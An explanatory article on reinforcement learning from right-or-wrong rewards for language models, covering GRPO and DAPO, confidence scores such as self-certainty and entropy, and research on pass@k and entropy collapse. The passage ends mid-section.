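# Model confidence and uncertainty as added training signals when language models learn from right-or-wrong rewards

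## Learning from right-or-wrong rewards, and what such rewards leave out

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, which produces a base model, and then train it further for particular kinds of work. For mathematics and programming, a standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. People supply questions and answers, but no worked solutions. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks each final answer against a known result (or runs the code against tests), and an update makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely.

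The checker marks each attempt right or wrong, so the reward carries at most one bit of information. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and the training software already has the probability the model assigned to each one. A growing number of methods use these probabilities as a second training signal, often to measure how confident the model was in one answer compared with its other answers to the same question.

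### From a group of answers to an update

Most of these methods modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO drops this network and compares answers with one another instead.

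The current model writes several complete answers to the same question. Each answer, with its reasoning, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common in later work. Every rollout then gets a reward. In DeepSeek's experiments the reward was a score from a learned reward model, but RLVR uses the checker's verdict directly: 1 for correct, 0 for wrong. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages, signed numbers that set how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each rollout:

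advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Some systems use +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. The standardising removes the difference.

With binary rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of correct rollouts in the group. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives them in closed form. If a share p is correct, each correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight rollouts gets about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. GRPO therefore favours successes that are rare within their group, regardless of how probable any particular answer was under the model.

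Every token in a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage. Training software often makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts, and the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. GRPO limits the drift with a device from PPO called clipping. For each token, take the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that wrote it. The update maximises the average of

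min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where the clip function holds the ratio inside the stated band and ε is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. If the advantage is negative, the push ends after a fall of 20%. GRPO as DeepSeek published it also subtracts a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model.

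### What DAPO changed

A year later, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with plain GRPO. The trained model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the fixes that raised the score to 50%, and many later methods build on DAPO rather than GRPO.

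One repair concerns clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 and no further, whereas a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which is no ceiling at all. Unlikely continuations gain ground slowly and likely ones freely. DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28 and leaves the lower one alone. (The ceiling for the unlikely token moves only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but over many updates the difference compounds.)

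DAPO changes how GRPO averages token losses. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, then over answers, so a token in a 4,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token answer. DAPO averages over all the tokens together, which gives them equal weight. It also replaces the fixed failing reward for answers that hit the length limit with a penalty that grows gradually near the limit, and it removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

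Dynamic sampling is the change in DAPO most relevant to confidence methods. It discards every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding it last raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change, although each change's measured gain depends on the order in which the researchers added them.

### Four answers to one question

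Suppose a model writes four answers to one question, two correct and two wrong. Within each pair, the model gave one answer a high probability and the other a low one. Below, we call the high-probability answers "sure" and the low-probability ones "unsure". There are several ways to compute this confidence, and they sometimes give different results.

| Rollout | Final answer | Model | Reward | Advantage |
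|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | sure | 1 | +1 |
| B | correct | unsure | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | sure | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | unsure | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. A and B have the same advantage, as do C and D.

Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *SCARL*, object that the GRPO advantage depends only on the rewards, so it ignores how confident the model was in each answer. A correct answer may be one the model would probably have produced again anyway, or a success it might not find a second time. A wrong answer may be a mistake the model is likely to repeat, or a stray attempt that may do no harm. Ordinary classifier training, by contrast, makes the strongest correction where the prediction and the label disagree most.

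The objection needs one qualification, because equal advantages do not produce equal changes in the model. The advantage multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, which is small for a token whose probability is already near 1, so an update changes A's tokens less than B's. On the other hand, answers like A appear in many more groups than answers like B, and the model is updated each time. Both effects are by-products of the sampling and the mathematics, not deliberate choices about how much A and B should count. Confidence methods differ on whether B should count for more than A.

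The advantage is also the same for every token inside a rollout. If B contains one decisive step and three hundred tokens of routine algebra, all of them get +1. If C goes wrong only in its last line, the sound reasoning before it also gets −1. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR*, argue that this coarse credit pushes models early towards a small set of safe solutions. Separate models that grade each reasoning step are one remedy, but they are expensive to train and open to exploitation. This is part of the appeal of a signal computed from the model's own probabilities, which needs no separate grading model.

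If all four answers in the example are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward's difference from the mean is 0 and no rollout gets an update. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such a uniform group, even when the answers differ widely in reasoning and in probability. Uniform groups are common when questions are very easy or very hard for the model. With eight rollouts, a question that the model solves 5% of the time gives an all-wrong group about 66% of the time, while one that it solves half the time gives a uniform group less than 1% of the time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) proves more generally that, with binary rewards and no reference-model penalty, the spread of rewards in a group caps the size of its gradient.

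Wasted rollouts use expensive computing time. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues found that generating rollouts took at least half of all training time. DAPO's filter keeps uniform groups out of the update, but only after the model has generated them. One later estimate is that DAPO needs roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. Its developers report, however, that their run reached a given score sooner with the filter than without it.

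### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. DAPO reports a rapid drop in entropy, called entropy collapse, in its first runs with plain PPO and GRPO. Entropy fell until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical.

Some loss of entropy is expected, since a model that has learned the right answer should spread its probability over fewer alternatives. Losing it too early is a problem. Near-identical rollouts tend to have the same outcome, so more groups contain only one reward value and fewer updates are useful. The model also can't be rewarded for an alternative solution it no longer samples. DAPO's looser upper clip kept entropy higher in its tests. Many confidence methods are meant to do the same, on the theory that entropy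 falls partly because updates keep strengthening answers the model was already sure of.

### Two ways to score a model

The cost of lost variety depends on how one measures success. Draw k answers to each problem. The average share that is correct is avg@k, an estimate of how often a single answer is right (pass@1). The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the k is pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k out of the n includes a correct one:

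pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Two models with the same avg@k can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have an expected avg@k of 50%, but at large k the first model's pass@k is nearly 100% and the second's is 50%. Pass@k also gives more weight to rare successes. A problem that a model solves in 1% of tries adds almost nothing to avg@k, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Pass@k counts a correct answer whether or not a user could pick it out from the wrong ones, so it measures which problems a model can solve at all more than how useful the model is day to day.

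### Does the training narrow what a model can solve?

DeepSeekMath already contained a hint of trouble. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers, but pass@k did not improve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned the hint into a dispute. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models led at k = 1, and as k rose into the tens or hundreds the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model finished about 9 points ahead at k = 128. One GRPO run, scored on held-out competition problems, shows the two measures moving in opposite directions:

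| | Base model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions more quickly that the base model could already reach, but teaches it nothing fundamentally new. On the 2024 AIME, all 19 problems that one trained model solved were among the 23 that its base model solved. To check whether the base model was just guessing, they read its reasoning on the hardest solvable problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model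 stayed ahead, so lost entropy explains only part of the gap.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models for these crossings at ordinary length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues relied on. Only one narrowly met a proper statistical standard for a crossing, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. The result depended heavily on the length limit, because base models tend to ramble and answers cut off by the limit count as wrong. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a well-supported one at 32,000.

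These results don't disprove the effect, because many of the failed tests had little power to detect a small loss. On 1,060 fresh problems at the longest limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model by about 2 points at k = 128, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no supported loss. Yang also trained four GRPO variants from one small base model, and all four fell behind it at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. The effect is therefore real in some models, but it is smaller than the early plots suggested, and this kind of training doesn't always produce it.

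A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems dropped out, so the total fell despite the gains. They explain this using the formula for pass@k. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%, so further updates on that question can only concentrate the model's probability. When they updated only on questions with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This required a nonzero advantage for groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward, which plain GRPO does not provide. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning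 Boundaries?* (2025) reports a starker example from visual mazes. The base model solved none of the harder mazes even with 512 attempts, while the trained model solved roughly 10% of those with two turns. The strong claim that such training never adds anything therefore looks wrong.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places these losses on borderline questions, where correct answers are rare and training can settle on another answer before it samples a correct one. Yang's counts fit this. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. In Yang's data, the whole loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of base-solved problems on which the trained model settled on a single repeated wrong answer, often the base model's most common error. Rollout C, from the four above, is this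 kind of answer. Once every rollout in the group is a copy of C, the group is uniform and plain GRPO gives it no correction.

### A second signal from the model's own probabilities

The correctness reward cannot distinguish C from D, but the model's probabilities can, and the software already computes many of them for the ratios used in clipping. A confidence method computes a score from those probabilities, usually compares it across the group, and uses it to change the reward or the advantage. It might increase the penalty on C or the reinforcement of B. In a uniform group, the rewards are all equal but the confidences rarely are, so a method can still use the differences in confidence as a training signal.

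If the model were trained on confidence alone, without the checker, A and C would get the same high reward and B and D the same low one. Training would then reinforce wrong answers given with high confidence and discourage correct ones given with low confidence. In Ke and colleagues' method, correctness determines the direction of every update and confidence affects only its size, so C is always penalized and the only choice is how heavily.

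## Measuring how sure a model is of its own answer

In the four-rollout example, A and C were "sure" and B and D were "unsure", but neither label was given a number. The scores that could measure this are all computed from probabilities the model assigns to text, but a method that works with one score may fail with another.

In the table below, n is the number of tokens in the rollout and V is the vocabulary size. At step t, pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and qₜ(v) is the probability it gave to vocabulary token v. Logarithms are natural.

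| Score | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Σₜ ln pₜ | stored log-probabilities |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ ln pₜ | stored log-probabilities |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | stored log-probabilities |
| Mean token probability | (1/n) Σₜ pₜ | stored log-probabilities |
| Token entropy | (1/n) Σₜ [−Σᵥ qₜ(v) ln qₜ(v)] | the full distribution at every step |
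| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σₜ [−(1/V) Σᵥ ln(V·qₜ(v))] | the full distribution at every step |
| Raw logit | the written token's score before conversion to a probability | the model's raw outputs |
| Reference-answer probability | P(known correct answer, given the question and the rollout's reasoning) | a known answer and an extra pass through the model |

Perplexity and entropy fall as confidence rises, so methods that use them as confidence scores flip the sign.

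### Scores from the tokens the model wrote

The summed log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces exactly this text. Ke and colleagues use it in SCARL. If the log-probabilities are already stored, computing the sum takes only one addition per token. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean. Perplexity rescales the mean, so both always rank rollouts by confidence in the same order.

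Mean token probability averages the probabilities themselves, so a single unlikely token affects it far less than it affects the mean log-probability. If one token in a 200-token answer drops from near certainty to a probability of 0.0001, the mean log-probability falls by 0.046, while the mean probability falls by only 0.005.

None of these scores depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens. A token with probability 0.5 counts the same whether one other token has the remaining 0.5 or thousands share it.

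Now give the example rollouts some numbers, and add a fifth rollout, E, which is long but written in equally predictable steps.

| Rollout | Tokens | Mean log-probability | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 200 | −0.10 | −20 | 1.11 |
| B and D | 300 | −0.20 | −60 | 1.22 |
| E | 600 | −0.10 | −60 | 1.11 |

The sum and the mean agree for the first four rollouts but conflict for E, where the model appears as unsure as in B by the sum and as sure as in A by the mean. Every token adds zero or a negative number to the sum, so a long answer scores low even if each step was obvious. The mean has the opposite weakness, because predictable padding raises it. If B went on for another 200 tokens at −0.01 each, its mean would rise from −0.20 to −0.124, most of the way to A's, even though the original reasoning stayed the same. Its sum would barely move, from −60 to −62.

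Ke and colleagues deliberately keep the sum rather than take the mean. They treat length as part of the model's behaviour because every rollout in a group answers the same question. The sum also did better in their own test.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) examined whether answer length affects confidence scores, using 64 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to each question in a mathematics benchmark. Longer answers tended to score as more confident on every measure plotted except self-certainty. On a second benchmark, perplexity also gave better scores to outputs with no usable answer, which often came from a model repeating itself or rambling. Dividing a score by answer length therefore doesn't make it independent of length.

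### Scores from the whole distribution

Entropy and self-certainty both use the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute little. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

A four-token vocabulary shows how entropy and self-certainty differ. If the token probabilities change from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005, the most likely token keeps the same probability. Entropy falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14, while self-certainty more than doubles, from 2.1 to 4.5.

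Both scores ignore which token the software drew. If the model puts 99% on one token and the software draws another, the step still counts as highly confident, even though the log-probability of the drawn token would be low.

Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the full distribution anyway. Storing the distributions is harder because a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, so in practice the software has to reduce each one to a single number as it goes. A common shortcut uses only the 20 or so most likely tokens, so two papers reporting "self-certainty" may report different quantities. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests a simpler score, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

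Xie and colleagues compute self-certainty from logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At each step, they take the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits and subtract the average logit. The result equals self-certainty plus a constant, and calculating it this way avoids taking logarithms of probabilities that have rounded to zero.

For single tokens, Xie and colleagues use the raw logit of the token the model wrote. They argue that probabilities can look equally confident across quite different choices, which hides real variation. But raw logits have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every logit at one step raises this score by 5 while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. They rescale the logits within each response to run from 0 to 1, which removes a shift common to the whole response but not one that varies between tokens. A high logit also doesn't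 show whether another token's logit was nearly as high.

### The probability of the reference answer

*RLPR* (2025) instead measures the model's confidence in the known correct answer. It keeps the model's reasoning, replaces the model's answer with the correct one, and averages the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer's tokens. This average serves as a reward in subjects where no program can check answers.

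This measures how strongly the reasoning leads the model towards the right answer, not how sure the model is of its own answer. Rollout C, which is confident but wrong, would usually score low. The score also depends on how the reference answer is written. A model about to write "0.5" may give "1/2" a low probability, although the two are equal. Sound and unsound reasoning score alike if both lead to the reference answer.

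### Comparing rollouts within a group

Ke and colleagues point out that log-likelihoods are not comparable across questions, and that their spread varies by orders of magnitude between models and stages of training. A mean log-probability of −0.10 therefore does not always indicate the same level of confidence. Log-probabilities also depend on the type of text. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored more than six billion tokens from five reasoning models. The most likely next token had an average log-probability of −0.26 when the model was writing ordinary words and −0.02 when it was writing digits. A question whose solution is mostly arithmetic will therefore tend to score higher than one that needs explanation, even if the model answers the arithmetic question less accurately.

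One way around this is to subtract the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the same text. More often, methods compare each rollout only with the others in its group, in one of three ways.

A **z-score** is a rollout's confidence minus the group's mean confidence, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO standardises rewards the same way, and Xie and colleagues do this with self-certainty. In the original group of four, A and C get +1 and B and D get −1, whether the z-scores are computed from sums or means. With E in the group, E gets −0.82 from the sums and +0.82 from the means. Standardising also turns tiny differences into large ones. Four rollouts with means of −0.100, −0.101, −0.100 and −0.101 would get the same +1 and −1 as the original four.

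**Ranks** keep the order of the rollouts' scores and discard the sizes of the gaps between them. Kang and colleagues use ranks to weight votes among finished answers, not for training. The rollout at rank r out of N gets (N − r + 1)^p votes, where p sets how steeply votes fall with rank. They chose ranks because summing raw scores makes the outcome depend on the scores' scale. With p = 1, and tied rollouts sharing the average, A and C get 3.5 votes each and B and D get 1.5 each. Ranking prevents an extreme score from dominating, but it counts a trivial gap as much as a large one.

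**Softmax shares.** Exponentiate each score and divide by the group's total, so that the shares are positive and add up to 1. On raw sums this breaks down. A and C would get half each, and B and D about two parts in a billion billion. Ke and colleagues first divide the sums by the group's standard deviation and by a temperature, which they set to 5:

share = exp(sum ÷ (5 × standard deviation)) ÷ total of the same quantity over the group

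A and C then get 0.30, and B and D get 0.20. Shares depend on group size, so the average share is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.125 in a group of eight.

All of these steps remove the group's overall level of confidence. So if the model is very sure of all its answers to one question and very unsure of all its answers to another, the normalised scores can be identical.

### Wording, path and answer

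A model can be unsure of its wording (whether to write "so" or "therefore"), its path (whether to factor an equation or use the quadratic formula) or its answer (12 or 14). Token probabilities reflect all three kinds of uncertainty, and the answer usually accounts for very few of the tokens. If B's answer is a single token and its probability drops from near 1 to 0.01, B's mean log-probability falls only from −0.20 to −0.215, even though the model is now very unsure of its answer.

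Models often split a long word into several tokens, which also adds noise to confidence scores. Zhou and colleagues found that the later tokens nearly always score as more certain than the first, because the first largely determines the rest. An answer full of long technical words therefore gets a higher confidence score, even if the model is no surer that the answer is correct. However, dropping the later tokens did not reliably improve the scores.

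In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether confidence scores reflect the logic that connects one step to the next. They drew ten answers per question from each of three models and picked the one with the highest score. Then they broke the connections, for example by shuffling the steps or preventing the model from attending to earlier ones, recomputed the scores, and picked again. The accuracy of the picks usually changed little and sometimes improved. They concluded that the scores mostly measure local fluency.

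That conclusion is plausible but somewhat stronger than the test supports. If a score is only slightly better than chance at picking right answers, its accuracy can't fall much when the logic is removed. Kang and colleagues show a worked example where an error in the first step lowers self-certainty for all the steps after it, but one example isn't enough to settle the question.

Even when only the answer's tokens are scored, the score depends on the surrounding text as well as on how sure the model is of the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares two answers that the same model gave to the same question under different prompts. In the prompt that had produced the first answer, that answer's token score was 0.187 higher than the other's. The two scores were almost equal in a neutral context, so the surrounding text accounts for nearly all of the gap.

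A method can measure uncertainty about the answer itself by comparing the final answers from several rollouts or by asking the model to state its confidence in words. Semantic entropy takes the first approach and groups answers that have the same meaning. Neither measure can be calculated from the token probabilities of a single rollout.

### How well confidence tracks correctness

When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, training doesn't require confidence scores to tell them apart. The correlation between confidence and correctness matters more when confidence can raise the reward by itself, or when every answer in a group gets the same verdict and confidence is the only source of differences in reward. In those cases, a confidence score unrelated to correctness adds noise, and one that is higher for wrong answers makes training worse.

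Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They drew 512 responses from each of five models to each of 258 questions, taken from two years of AIME problems and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, and how often, given two questions, the one the model answers more accurately has the higher average score. Random guessing would give 0.5 on both measures.

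| Score (20 most likely tokens) | Right against wrong answer, same question | More against less accurately answered question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Logit gap, 1st to 20th token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

So confidence is a better guide to which questions a model finds easy than to which of its answers to a question are right. The first column is the relevant one for GRPO, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. Normalising within the group removes the differences between questions, where the signal was stronger.

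Only the second measure includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which explains part of the difference between the columns. Without those questions, self-certainty's second figure falls to 0.661, no longer clearly above the first.

The results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Self-certainty ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question with probability 0.672 on Qwen3-8B but 0.529 on GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy is no better than guessing on Qwen3-8B (0.499) but is among the best scores on the small Gemma 4 model (0.666). Someone building a method should therefore test the chosen score on the model they intend to train. They should also compare answers only within each question, because pooling can make a score look better than it is. Self-certainty reaches 0.797 when all answers are pooled, but about 99%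 of those right–wrong pairs come from different questions, and the figure is 0.584 for pairs from the same question.

The limited information about correctness is mostly near the end of a response. Using only the last 1,000 tokens raises entropy's same-question figure from 0.532 to 0.589, while using only a short opening gives a result close to guessing. *ERR+* (2026) similarly reports that entropy declines more sharply over the course of correct reasoning than of incorrect reasoning. However, its averages combine traces from different problems, so the contrast may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty.

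These measurements are of finished models, but Ke and colleagues also tracked separation during training. They took the gap in summed log-probability between right and wrong rollouts in the same group and divided it by the typical spread among rollouts with the same outcome. Late in a DAPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model, this ratio was 0.65, and with SCARL it was 1.06. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a right rollout would outscore a wrong one about 68% of the time at the first ratio and about 77% at the second. Summed log-probability falls as a rollout gets longer, so some of this separation would appear simply if wrong rollouts tended to be longer.

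The gap between the confidence scores of correct and incorrect answers can also shrink during training. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses self-certainty as the only reward. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on programming problems and compared it, after 105 steps, with one trained by GRPO on real test results. Self-certainty training had raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, so the two groups overlapped more and the score became less informative about correctness.

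### Loss of discrimination in long reasoning

The probability of the reference answer has its own problem. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B-Base to each of 128 questions from MMLU-Pro and 128 from GPQA-Diamond. This gave 1,024 responses per benchmark, none longer than 1,536 tokens. They separated the responses with right answers from those with wrong ones, and fitted a curve to each set to show how the reference answer's probability changed with the length of the reasoning.

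The two curves moved closer together as the reasoning grew longer. The variance of the probability also fell, both within each 100-token band of response length and among the eight responses to the same question, so good and bad reasoning received increasingly similar rewards in longer traces.

The evidence consists of fitted trends, with no separation figure like those of Zhou and colleagues. Length is also confounded with difficulty, since hard questions tend to draw longer reasoning, and the model may assign the reference answer a low probability at any length when it can't solve the question. A cleaner test would lengthen the reasoning on a fixed set of questions. The limit of 1,536 tokens is also short for a reasoning model, so how far the trend continues is unknown.

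Kao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. The log-probability of the answer given the reasoning is a difference between two larger quantities:

ln P(answer, given reasoning) = ln P(reasoning and answer) − ln P(reasoning)

Earlier work found that the per-token log-probability of a long generated text stays close to a value set by the model's entropy, whatever the text. If both terms on the right settle towards such values, their difference depends little on the particular reasoning. The proof assumes that average entropy per token eventually stops rising, and that the leftover deviations of two traces of similar length become nearly equal.

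The result depends mostly on the second assumption. For two traces of the same length, the difference in leftover deviations is the whole difference in the answer's log-probability, so assuming that it vanishes comes close to assuming the result. The earlier findings don't establish this assumption because they concern deviations divided by length, and the deviation per token can approach zero while the total keeps growing. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question when the assumption holds.

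If the rewards in a group converge, GRPO scales the tiny differences between them into advantages of normal size, even if those differences are noise, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. *RLPR* discards groups whose rewards vary too little. This removes the worst cases, but only after the model has generated every rollout in them.

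## Deciding whether sure or unsure answers should count for more

Plain GRPO gives the two correct rollouts, A and B, the same score, and it also scores the two wrong ones, C and D, equally. A confidence method gives different scores within each pair. Researchers mostly agree on how to treat the wrong answers but disagree about the correct ones.

| Rollout | If unsure successes count for more | If sure successes count for more | Effect of the update on entropy |
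|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, sure | weaker reinforcement | stronger reinforcement | lowers it |
| B: correct, unsure | stronger reinforcement | weaker reinforcement | raises it |
| C: wrong, sure | stronger penalty | stronger penalty | raises it |
| D: wrong, unsure | weaker penalty | weaker penalty | lowers it |

The last column comes from a theoretical result derived below. Under either policy, the update makes B more likely, so favouring correct answers the model is unsure of makes it surer of them.

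SCARL (Ke and colleagues) and UCAS (Xie and colleagues) both follow the second column. So does CDE, which adds a reward bonus for high perplexity. ACE penalises errors that have become more likely than they were under a reference model. On the other side, the simplest rule multiplies a reward of +1 or −1 by the model's confidence, which counts A above B and still penalises C most. ConfClip is one such method.

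LESS is a weaker example. In *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for reinforcing predictable stretches of text that recur across correct answers. But their formula never raises a token's advantage above its original value, and tokens where the model was uncertain keep their full advantage. LESS therefore treats predictable text differently depending on whether the answers containing it were correct, but gives it no more weight than uncertain text.

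### Penalising sure errors

The model will probably repeat an error it finds likely, and each repeat uses a sample that could have produced a correct answer. This is how Yang's trained models did worse at large k. Ke and colleagues also trained a variant that gave unsure answers more weight whether they were right or wrong, so it penalised D more than C. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this variant's average pass@32 was 56.6%, compared with 56.4% without any weighting and 57.1% with the full method. That favours penalising C more, but a half-point difference on one small model is weak evidence.

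Penalising sure wrong answers more heavily carries two risks. The first is that the checker can make mistakes. If it rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", the model may well be sure of its answer, and the method then penalises a correct answer most heavily. The second is that the penalty can also make other answers less likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the change in one answer's log-probability as a sum over every answer in the group, each weighted by its advantage and by how much the two answers' gradients overlap. If the wrong answers' gradients are large enough and overlap enough with the others, every answer loses probability, including the correct ones. This seems most likely when a sure wrong answer shares most of its steps with a correct solution.

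### The case for sure successes

One argument is that most users see a single answer, so a model that repeats a dependable method is more useful to them than one with five methods that each work sometimes. Chen, Li and colleagues measured how much of the predictable text in correct answers recurs across those answers. This overlap correlated with accuracy at r = 0.94 across mathematics benchmarks, and the two rose together during GRPO training.

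Neither finding shows that the overlap causes the accuracy. Easy benchmarks have higher accuracy and more routine solutions, so difficulty could explain the correlation. Training that lowers entropy will make answers more alike even if it teaches nothing useful.

Another argument is that an unsure success may be a lucky guess, or a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. The checker tests only the final answer, so it can't separate these cases from sound solutions. How much this matters depends on the questions. A random guess passes a four-option question 25% of the time, but almost never passes an AIME question, where the answer is an integer from 0 to 999. On both kinds of question, a model can still reach the right answer through errors that cancel out.

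Favouring unsure successes makes the problem worse. Suppose half of each group is correct, so the unweighted advantages are +1 and −1. An approach that works a share g of the time gets an average push of g − (1 − g), which is positive when g is above 50%. Now weight unsure successes by 1.22 and unsure errors by 0.82. The average push on an approach the model is unsure of becomes 1.22g − 0.82(1 − g), which is positive when g is above about 40%. When the model is sure of an approach, the weights swap and the threshold rises to about 60%. Training can then reinforce an unsure approach that fails more often than it works, while discouraging a sure one that works 55% of the time. Multiplying rewards by confidence avoids this, because successes and errors of equal sureness get equal weight and both thresholds stay at 50%.

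It doesn't follow that confidence is a good filter for bad reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, but did not compare sound and unsound reasoning among the right ones, and Kim and Kim's tests cast doubt on whether such scores reflect reasoning. Answers from a flawed shortcut that is usually right would also look sure, and favouring sure successes would entrench the shortcut. A direct test would grade the reasoning in correct rollouts and compare the sure ones with the unsure ones. Ke and colleagues did not do this for SCARL, so the objection remains unanswered.

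### The case for unsure successes

The main argument for giving rare solutions extra weight is that they otherwise disappear. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a question and uses one 50% of the time and the other 5%. Each gets the same advantage per use, but the common method appears ten times as often, so it is reinforced ten times as much. Extra weight on the rare method only partly corrects this. We 1.22 for the rare method and 0.82 for the common one shrink the tenfold difference by a factor of about 1.5.

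A related but less convincing argument is that training the model further on correct answers it was sure of is wasted, because it has already mastered them. GRPO already reduces updates on mastered questions. When seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only 0.38. High confidence in one rollout also doesn't mean that the model has mastered the question. For example, half of the rollouts in A's group are wrong.

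Results from training are mixed. In Ke and colleagues' comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, adding SCARL to DAPO raised average pass@32 from 67.1% to 69.5%. UCAS reached only 59.9%, well below plain GRPO at 66.0%, even though it adjusts all four cases in the same direction as SCARL. Xie and colleagues report large gains over DAPO in their own experiments. The direction of the weighting evidently doesn't determine the result. Isolating its effect would require keeping the treatment of errors fixed and swapping only the weights on A and B, which Ke and colleagues' ablations don't do.

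### What the choice does to entropy

SCARL and UCAS are both meant to slow entropy collapse. The theory behind this comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Let π(a) be the probability of choosing token a at a given position in the text, and z(a) its logit.

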